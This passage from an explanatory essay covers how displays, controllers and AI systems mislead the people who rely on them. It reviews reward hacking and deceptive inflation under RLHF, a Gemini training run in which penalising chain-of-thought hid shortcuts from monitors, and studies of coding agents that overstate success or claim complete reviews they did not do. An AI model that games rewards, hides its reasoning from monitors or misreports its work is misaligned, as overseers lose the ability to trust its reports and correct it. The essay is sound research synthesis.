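| Three Mile Island | A light showed the command to close a valve, and operators took it for the valve's position | In signs of a leak on other instruments |
| Royal Majesty | An estimated position looked the same as a satellite position | On the GPS receiver's own screen, and in the Loran-C receiver |
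| Boeing 737 MAX | A function that pilots had not heard of acted on one faulty sensor | In the second sensor, which MCAS did not use |
| Stuxnet's pressure attack | Recorded readings replaced live ones | In the live signals, before the malware replaced them |

The operators would also have needed different things to avoid the mistake. At Three Mile Island, a label reading "close signal sent" would have made clear that the light did not show the valve's position, though operators would still have had to interpret the other instruments. The officers of the Royal Majesty already knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but they needed an alarm that kept sounding until someone responded, or a habit of checking the receiver. The Lion Air pilots needed to know that MCAS existed, and to recognise what it was doing and stop it within a short time.

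At Natanz, the engineers' knowledge of the control system could have misled them, because the malware had changed both the inputs to the program they had installed and what the screens showed. Knowing the reporting policy in a machine's manual helps only if the machine follows it.

Unlike the accidents, the Stuxnet attack also involved someone choosing what the operators would see. A jammed valve or a loose cable misleads operators only if the system's design happens to allow it. Stuxnet's designers could study what operators expected to see and show it to them deliberately, so good performance in ordinary fault tests is weak evidence of resistance to such an attack.

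These cases cannot show how often displays mislead people, because investigators study occasions when something went wrong. Accident reports do not usually cover a crew that notices a bad GPS position and switches to Loran-C. The important reading is also much easier to pick out afterwards than during an emergency.

### What the investigators concluded

Some of the lessons people now take from these cases come from the official investigations, and others are later interpretations. The Three Mile Island commission found that the light showed only a command and that it contributed to the confusion. Designers may go further than this finding and conclude that every indicator should measure the result of a command.

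In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB itself named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on warning signs. It recommended that integrated bridge systems, which link a ship's navigation equipment, compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to any large difference. It also wanted important alarms to continue until someone silenced them, and manufacturers to analyse in advance how the connected equipment could fail. It was more tentative about the officers' thinking, writing only that they "may have believed" a second source was unnecessary.

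The two inquiries into the 737 MAX had different purposes. KNKT states that its reports do not assign blame. It criticised the reliance on one sensor but, as World of Aviation reports, found that the design had met all certification requirements. The House committee's Democratic majority did assign blame in its report. Claims Journal quotes the report's criticism of Boeing's technical assumptions, Boeing management's "lack of transparency" and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The view that the crashes were a failure of trust calibration is a later interpretation. It does not fit the Lion Air crash well, because the pilots could neither trust nor distrust a function they didn't know existed.

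The public account of Stuxnet comes mainly from private analysts who studied its code, so the attackers' aims are largely inferred. Langner believes they wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives without causing an obvious disaster, and to make the plant's engineers think they couldn't understand its control systems. If he is right, the attack would have worked best when the engineers blamed the centrifuges or their own lack of skill and kept trusting the readings.

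## Machines rewarded for how things look

The Stuxnet attackers had to break into a controller to control what its operators saw. A machine can also mislead its operators without an intruder, if its design or training favours reports that produce a particular response. For example, a plant's owner might pay a supplier for every hour the plant runs, and the supplier might tune the controller to report few faults. The assistant in the earlier software example hid incompatible versions to help its user, whereas this controller would hide faults to keep the plant running. Calling that the controller's aim means only that its design favours some outcomes over others.

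Economists have studied this situation since about 1980 as a game between a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who must decide what to do. How much the receiver can learn depends on how far their aims differ and on whether the sender can lie, can stay silent but not lie, or must follow a reporting rule chosen in advance.

### When false reports cost nothing

Economists call communication "cheap talk" if the sender can say anything, true or false, without a direct penalty. Suppose a controller has measured a pump's highest safe load, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The operator wants to set the load at that level, but the controller is also rewarded for output, so its reward is highest when the load is 10 higher. If the operator believed its figures, the controller would get the most reward by adding 10 to each one. An operator who expected this would subtract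 10, and the controller would then have to add 20. Because each correction leads to a larger exaggeration, the operator can't rely on the controller's figures to find the exact safe load.

A vaguer report can give the controller no reason to misreport, and so the operator no reason to disbelieve it. Suppose the controller reports "low" for safe loads below 30 and "high" for the rest, and the operator sets the load to the middle of the reported range, at 15 or 65. When the safe load is exactly 30, the controller does best with a load of 40, which is 25 away from both settings, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. When the safe load is lower, "low" brings the setting closer to the controller's ideal, and when it is higher, "high" does.

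Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the most informative equilibrium leaves the receiver better off when the two sides' preferences are closer. If the controller's ideal load were only 5 above the operator's, the reports could distinguish three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47. If it were 25 or more above, the reports could carry no information.

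MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that a sender and receiver with the same interests can reach an equilibrium that reveals everything, while messages between directly opposed parties convey no information. Messages are also uninformative if the controller benefits from running the plant whether or not it is healthy. If a message could persuade the operator to run the plant, the controller would send it every shift, and the operator would learn to ignore it.

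The loss of detail also hurts the sender. Before learning the truth, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. A controller that could guarantee exact figures would often do better than one free to exaggerate.

### Evidence a machine can withhold but not forge

Other models assume that the sender has evidence it can withhold but cannot fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, and treats it and cheap talk as two ends of a range. An AI agent's statement that its tests passed is close to cheap talk. An execution log, which other software records as the agent works, is closer to evidence if the agent can't edit it, though the agent may still be able to withhold it.

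When a controller can withhold evidence but not fake it, the operator should often treat silence as bad news. Suppose a pump's condition is graded from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with all grades equally likely, and the controller holds a genuine certificate showing the grade. The controller benefits if the operator thinks the pump is in good condition. If the operator assumed that a pump without a certificate was average, at 5.5, controllers with grades of 6 or more would show theirs. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so controllers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average for silence would fall to 2, and those with a 3 would show their certificates, followed by those with a 2. Only a controller with a grade of 1 has no reason to show its certificate.

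This argument depends on the operator knowing that the certificate exists. Suppose instead that a controller is rewarded for keeping the plant running, faults occur in 30% of shifts, and a tamper-proof log of the pump's condition survives in 80% of shifts. The controller shows every surviving log that records a healthy pump and withholds the rest. Over 1,000 shifts, the operator sees 560 healthy logs and gets nothing in the other 440. Of those 440 shifts, 300 have a fault and 140 have a healthy pump but a lost log, so the chance of a fault when no log appears is 68%, not 100%. If the log survived in only 20% of shifts, that chance would be 35%, barely above the 30% base rate. Unreliable record-keeping therefore makes it harder for the operator to tell when a controller is withholding a record.

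The inference also fails if the operator doesn't notice what is missing. The Lion Air pilots could hardly have asked why their aircraft gave no information about MCAS. The urn experiment suggested that a general warning that something is hidden may not be enough. To interpret silence well, the operator also needs to know which result the machine favours, since a controller that earned money from repairs would withhold evidence of healthy pumps instead.

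Operators also spend much of their time working with alarms, and they normally take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. That inference is reasonable when a device is designed to report problems and is working, but not when a machine is rewarded if the operator doesn't learn of them.

### Persuading an operator who knows the rule

A sender who commits to a reporting rule in advance can do better than one who is free to lie. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out but must report its full result honestly.

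A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge understands this, sees an even chance that each of the 60 is guilty, and convicts them all.

The same reasoning applies to a plant. Suppose there is a fault in 30% of shifts, and the operator will keep the plant running only if the chance of a fault is at most 20%. With no reports, the operator would stop it every time. The controller benefits whenever the plant runs. Its best reporting policy is to report "clear" whenever the plant is healthy and also in a share *q* of shifts with a fault, where *q* is as large as the operator will tolerate:

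0.3*q* ÷ (0.7 + 0.3*q*) = 0.2, so *q* ≈ 0.583

Over 1,000 shifts, the controller reports "clear" in all 700 healthy shifts and in 175 of the 300 with a fault. It reports "fault" in the other 125, so the plant runs 87.5% of the time. The chance of a fault is 20% (175 ÷ 875) after a "clear" report and 100% after a "fault" report, and the operator's beliefs match both figures.

To see what the reports are worth, suppose the operator gains 1 from each healthy shift the plant runs, loses 4 from each faulty one, and gains or loses nothing by stopping the plant. Running the plant then breaks even when the chance of a fault is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4.

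| Reporting policy | Shifts in which the plant runs | Of those, shifts with a fault | Operator's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report every fault | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Report "clear" in 58.3% of faults | 875 | 175 | 0 |

The operator knows the policy and interprets every report correctly, but ends up no better off than with no reports. The reports improve the operator's forecasts, lowering their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.14, but this doesn't help the operator because a "clear" report brings them only to the break-even point. Calibration alone therefore doesn't protect an operator from a machine that controls what it reveals.

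Both features of this example are general. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that action is right, as the operator is after a "fault" report. In other cases, the sender typically leaves the receiver only just willing to do what the sender wants. If a cautious operator stopped the plant at exactly 20%, the controller could report slightly more faults and keep almost all of its advantage.

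Bayes' rule requires only that the operator's beliefs average out to the starting probability. Here, the operator's estimated fault probability is 20% on 87.5% of shifts and 100% on the other 12.5%, which averages to 30%. Within that limit, the controller can produce any distribution of beliefs. It gains because the operator's decision changes abruptly at 20%, so a fault probability of 100% is no worse for the controller than one of 21%.

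#### Tolerant operators learn less

An operator with a stricter standard would force the controller to reveal more. If the limit were 10% rather than 20%, the controller could hide only about 26% of faults. If the limit were 30%, the operator would run the plant without any reports, so the controller would do best to reveal nothing. The operator's preferences would be closer to the controller's, but less information would pass between them. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this contrasts with earlier work on strategic communication. Cheap talk generally becomes more informative as preferences converge.

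Operators could benefit from this by committing in advance to a limit below their true break-even point. With the costs in the table and a binding limit of 10%, the plant would run in about 778 shifts, 78 of them with a fault, and the operator would gain about 389. Keeping to the limit might be difficult, because an operator who received a report implying a 15% chance of a fault would still profit from running the plant. A controller that could predict this would gain nothing by revealing more.

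#### How well the model fits machines

Much depends on the assumption that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender is a prosecutor, and they can expect the law to prevent both. Software may impose the same constraint on an ordinary controller, since a programmed rule applies in every shift, even when its designers would have preferred a different report.

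*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the commitment is incomplete. In its example, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever a political leader wants, and the firm that reads it can't tell which. Suppose the controller at the plant reports honestly in 41.7% of shifts, and in the rest its manufacturer makes it always report "clear". The operator would see the same pattern as in the table. If the override were any more common, "clear" would imply more than a 20% chance of a fault and the operator would stop the plant every time, so a manufacturer could lose by interfering too often.

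A controller with a poor sensor that missed 58.3% of faults and never raised a false alarm would produce the same pattern. The operator should act the same way in either case for now, but only a manufacturer with an interest in hiding faults has a reason to oppose a better sensor.

Real operators may fare worse than the theory suggests. Kamenica (2019) stresses that persuasion in this sense works on rational people who understand how the information comes about. An operator who took "clear" to mean "no fault" would run the plant in the same 875 shifts but would not set money aside for 175 breakdowns.

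### How training can reward appearances

A machine can acquire a self-serving reporting policy without anyone choosing it. Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's attempts at a task and pick the one they think is better, a program learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the model to score well on those predictions. The method rewards good work only if the people judging it can recognise it.

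Human evaluators often see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of people who rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it used. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators could see everything, in which case a large enough number of their choices would determine the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues work out what training rewards when evaluators must guess at what they can't see.

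The paper's main example is an agent that installs two pieces of graphics software, Nvidia drivers and a package called CUDA. Evaluators see only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed with the errors hidden.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose the CUDA installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 5, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a failure is worth −5, or −6 if the error messages are missing and someone has to search for the problem. Evaluators recognise successes and error messages. When they see neither, they think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation, so they value a silent log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

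| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as evaluators see it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and discards errors | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these judgments teaches the agent to discard errors, even if the evaluators aren't especially naive. They will rate a silent log above an error message as long as they think there is less than an 83% chance that the silent log hides a failure. Evaluators penalise an agent in full for a failure it reports, but if it hides the failure, they judge it as mildly as an agent that did nothing.

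Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on judgments from a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. These tests confirm the mathematics in a very small problem, but they don't show that commercial models behave this way. As evidence that they do, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time.

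### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Evaluators can err in two directions. Their overestimation of an attempt is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and their underestimation is the shortfall in the opposite case. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained model with the best possible one:

- Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the trained model more, on average, and that its work looks better to them.
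- Overjustification means that evaluators underestimate the trained model less, on average, but that its work is actually worse.

The agent that discards errors shows deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" here means that the training reward favours behaviour that gives people false beliefs, not that the agent intends to deceive them.

Overjustification is a less obvious problem because it gives people a more accurate picture. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs a package called NumPy, and the standard log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. The agent can switch on a long log, which proves the success but wastes the reader's time. Suppose a success is worth 5 and having to read the long log subtracts 1. Evaluators who think an empty log is equally likely to mean that the agent succeeded or that it skipped the job will value the empty log at 2.5 and the long log at 4. Training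 then favours the long log, although a success without it is worth 5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The paper's main theorem states that if training produces a model that looks best but isn't best, the model must show at least one of these failures. The comparison is with a model that is truly best but doesn't look best. The reasoning starts from the fact that the gap between appearance and reality is the difference between the two errors:

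apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained model has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best model, so the gap between the two values is larger for the trained model. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained model must involve more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation combined with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true value is overjustification.

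#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when the behaviour that looks best isn't the best behaviour, so it doesn't imply that every gap in what evaluators see leads to trouble. It assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same display, that evaluators make unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behaviour that scores highest. The theorem's evaluators favour whichever attempt they expect to be worth more, using the same kind of formula as the fallible reader in the earlier manual example. Real training is less thorough, which could make the failures weaker. Real evaluators are also less consistent, which Lang and colleagues expect to cause problems at least as bad.

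Their analysis also leaves out self-reports, since it assumes that what evaluators see depends only on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent tells them. Lang and colleagues mention, as a further problem, an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells the owner that the savings are growing. Most AI agents write a summary of their own work, so they have more ways to improve appearances than the agent in the theorem.

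The incentive to hide failures also depends on what the evaluators believe. If they knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, appearances would match reality on average and the incentive would disappear. In the CUDA example, they would realise that there was a failure behind every silent log and would value each such log at −6. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic.

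A well-informed evaluator prevents the problem here, even though a well-informed operator gained nothing from the persuasive controller. The two cases differ in what earns the reward. The controller benefited whenever the operator's belief was on the favorable side of 20%. If its reward had instead equaled the operator's estimate of the chance that the plant was healthy, it would have gained nothing by hiding faults, because a calibrated operator's estimates average 70% under every reporting policy.

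#### Correcting for what evaluators cannot see

Developers could try to correct for the evaluators' limited view when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their two examples, assuming they knew exactly what the evaluators believed. The correction produced the best behaviour in three versions where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

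In the fourth version, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so no analysis of the evaluators' choices can show how much they would object to discarding them. Lang and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the full record for some attempts, which costs more, or finding ways for them to question the model about what they can't see.

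### When the reward reaches a model's reasoning

Automatic graders can create the same incentive as human ones. AI developers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns a training reward through a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the program. The Japanese outlet ITmedia reports in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in April 2026 and found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

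Reward hacking isn't inevitable, however. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), the security company Gray Swan measured it in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to at least 10% for several other companies' models.

Developers can catch some of this behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, the text that many models write while they work on a problem. This text often contains explicit descriptions of the shortcuts a model is taking. But if a reward or penalty depends on the text, training may change what the model writes without changing what it does.

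Google described a case of this in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

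These figures imply that a person who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse. If the 26% rise means that 100 reward hacks became 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Mentioned hacks fell much less than the 61% drop in wording suggests, perhaps because the model discussed each one more briefly.

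The reasoning also became weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose the model took a shortcut in 10% of tasks at the start and 12.6% at the end, and never mentioned one it hadn't taken. Among tasks where the reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the share in which the model had taken one would then have risen from 1.2% to 5.0%. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its reward hacks at the end, so the reasoning remained useful to anyone who knew how its reliability had changed.

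Google compared this run with a similar one in which the training reward no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google compared only two runs, one of them small, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the incident as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal, according to the passage quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

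#### Similar accidents at other companies

Other developers have exposed reasoning to their graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and in at least one earlier incident. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

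The damage may depend on how much the reasoning affects the reward. OpenAI also found that graders had been able to read the reasoning of some recent models during training, but presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. A grader's scores may hardly depend on the reasoning even when the grader can read it, whereas the penalty in Google's run gave the model a direct incentive to stop mentioning shortcuts.

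#### Training a model to admit its shortcuts

Models may also fail to mention shortcuts when nothing penalises them for it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and rewarded the models for choosing that answer. After this training, 88% of responses followed a hint without admitting it. The figure was 99% for models that had first been taught to resist the hints.

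They had more success with models that they first taught to acknowledge a hint's influence. Those models then admitted the hints' influence 94% of the time, so only 6% of their responses were undetected reward hacks. The models had learned to disclose the shortcut rather than avoid it. The researchers had also chosen the hints and knew how to look for them, so the result doesn't show that a model would admit to a shortcut nobody had anticipated.

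## How accurately AI agents report their own work

Training can reward an agent for looking successful, so users have reason to doubt agents' reports about their own work. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 compared such reports with records of what the agents had done. All three covered coding agents, whose software records every action in detail.

### The plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records of a coding agent's task: the stated plan, the executed log and the self-report. The agent writes the plan before or during the work and the report at the end. Other software records the log as the agent works, listing each action, such as reading a file or running a command.

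Many users read little except the final report. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 logged actions, while the median report contained four claims. The developers described earlier rarely watched their agents work and used shortcuts to review the results. Displaying the log better may not solve this problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found plain action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

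Other agents also rely on these reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent resuming a long task depends on records from earlier sessions. If a record contains a false claim, the next agent may build on it without repeating the work that would expose the error.

### How much of the work a report mentions

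Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions, and about 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model split each session's final report into separate claims. Simple rules, and a language model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

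omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report matches. If a log contains 60 actions and the report's claims match three of them, omission is 95%. Across 5,115 sessions, omission averaged 90.6%, so the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. The median report mentioned about 5%.

Much of this omission occurs because the reports are short, and a useful, honest summary could easily have 90% omission by this measure. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can cover at most 6.8% of them, even if one claim is "I updated all twelve files". The measure also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one, though a user may care only about the deletion. It compares only the last message with the log of the whole session, although sessions averaged about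 seven agent messages and some of the earlier ones may have covered the earlier work.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the list leaves out real actions or includes wrong ones. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part. This score also depends on length. A list of five correct actions for a log of 59 would score 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 59), or 0.16, slightly above the median of 0.14.

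The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. How much a report leaves out therefore gives a user little indication of whether the code will need correcting.

### Drift towards the plan

In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined whether the final report resembled what the agent did or what it had planned.

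The index compares an agent's report with its plan and its log, each reduced to a sequence of action types. It is the share of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appears in the same order in the log. For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads and edits the file but never runs the test, then reports doing all three. All of the report's sequence appears in the plan but only two thirds appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and a negative index means the reverse.

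Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports match the log when agents keep to their plans, but become closer to the plan when agents depart from it.

Part of this relationship follows from how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich defined the measures. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the whole plan. Any part of the report that matches the plan then also matches the log, so the index cannot be above zero, whatever the agent writes. A log with only one or two types of action is likely to match neither the plan nor the report, which raises both the departure from the plan and the index. The relationship remained almost as strong after they adjusted for the lengths of the plan,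 log and report, but length doesn't capture the variety of actions in a log. Repeating the analysis with reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the correlation comes from the definitions. Until someone does this, the drift is plausible but its size is uncertain.

### Claims that the records do not support

A report can leave out most of an agent's actions without containing anything false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims lacked support in the log, using a language model as the judge, which classed 35.3% as unsupported. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56%, not much better than chance. The model had judged 67% of these claims to be supported, compared with 36% for the human coder.

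Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore report the 35.3% figure without drawing any conclusion from it. They think the true rate is probably higher, because the model's mistakes mostly favoured the agent. The hand-checked sample cannot give a better estimate because they chose its claims to cover the judge's different verdicts rather than to represent all claims. In one clear example from the sample, an agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no such command.

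Yang and colleagues used human judgment instead. They randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each where they could, and excluded unsuitable ones, which left 435 reports about work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or could not establish it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

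An agent may claim more than it has checked and still be right, so the 37% of reports did not necessarily all contain something false. But a user who relies on such a claim is trusting a guess. Of the 162 reports, 100 had more than one unfaithful claim, so a user who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report.

#### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues studied separate cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

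| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence that several components could have caused |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was part of a code change that the project had merged before the fix existed |

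Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the code correctly and passed 225 tests, but the changes were not where the user needed them. A user who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong.

The shares describe errors that users noticed, so they may not apply to the 435 sampled reports. Users are likely to notice a feature that still doesn't work, but may never discover a miscounted file or a wrong explanation. They also have less reason to complain if an agent understates its success. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

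#### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues used the four categories to build FaithDetector, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It receives a report and the records that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each one with the records. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports and compared its results with those of the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

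FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The simple request found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. F1, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simple request. These rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. Over a third of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim.

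These results suggest that reports are often checkable when the log is available, and that a language model checks them much better with specific guidance. Yang and colleagues caution that their human annotations may share some errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Both studies used SWE-chat, so they do not independently confirm each other. The developers in this dataset chose to record their sessions and worked on public projects. Their agents may behave differently from agents that companies use on private code, and from newer models.

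### Claims to have read every file

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of agents' claims about how much of the material they had read. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own records show it did not do. The test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: checking the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of a computer network, deciding whether a payments program is ready for release, checking a set of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next round of work.

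Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and ran each task 20 times per model. Each task had 100 to 519 files, with one to four planted defects, and all the files fit at once in every proprietary model's working memory. The researchers instructed the agent to explain the scope of its review and did not pressure it to exaggerate. Gemini refused three tasks because of its security safeguards, which left 1,140 runs.

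The study counted a file as "touched" if even one line found only in that file appeared in the results of the agent's actions. Even by this lenient test, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. For those runs, a language model judged whether the agent's report disclosed the gap, did not disclose it, or claimed a complete review.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
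|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or fails to disclose that the review was incomplete. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6's reports falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs, but failed to disclose an incomplete review in 54.

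In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it had read material from only 136 of them. A reader could easily conclude that it had inspected them all.

#### What the missed defects show

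Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The ratio between the two miss rates is approximate because the totals combine five tasks with different numbers of defects, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

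Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the largest share of defects, at 76.8%. Disclosure was especially common in the proof task, which had some of the hardest defects. These agents were the most honest about what they had covered, so a user who read their reports would at least know that part of the review remained to be done.

In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines, so an agent could leave most of the material unread without Smyth and colleagues counting its review as incomplete.

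#### How much a claim of completeness is worth

Based on the counts in the table, before reading a report in this test, a reader could put the chance that the agent touched every file at 32%. If the report discloses no gap, the chance rises only to 366 ÷ (366 + 213 + 409), or 37%, assuming that agents that touched every file disclosed no gap. The likelihood ratio for such a report is about 1.24, which is low because most agents with gaps didn't disclose them either.

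An agent's explicit claim that its review was complete is weak evidence that it was. Even if all 366 agents that touched every file had made that claim, it would have been true in at most 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. An agent's admission that it missed something is much stronger evidence of a gap, since agents have little reason to invent one.

These percentages are not estimates for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding by spreading evidence across large collections of files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. An agent asked to review three short files would be much more likely to review them all fully. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. Five tasks are also too few to represent all the work people give to agents.

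### When agents delegate the reading

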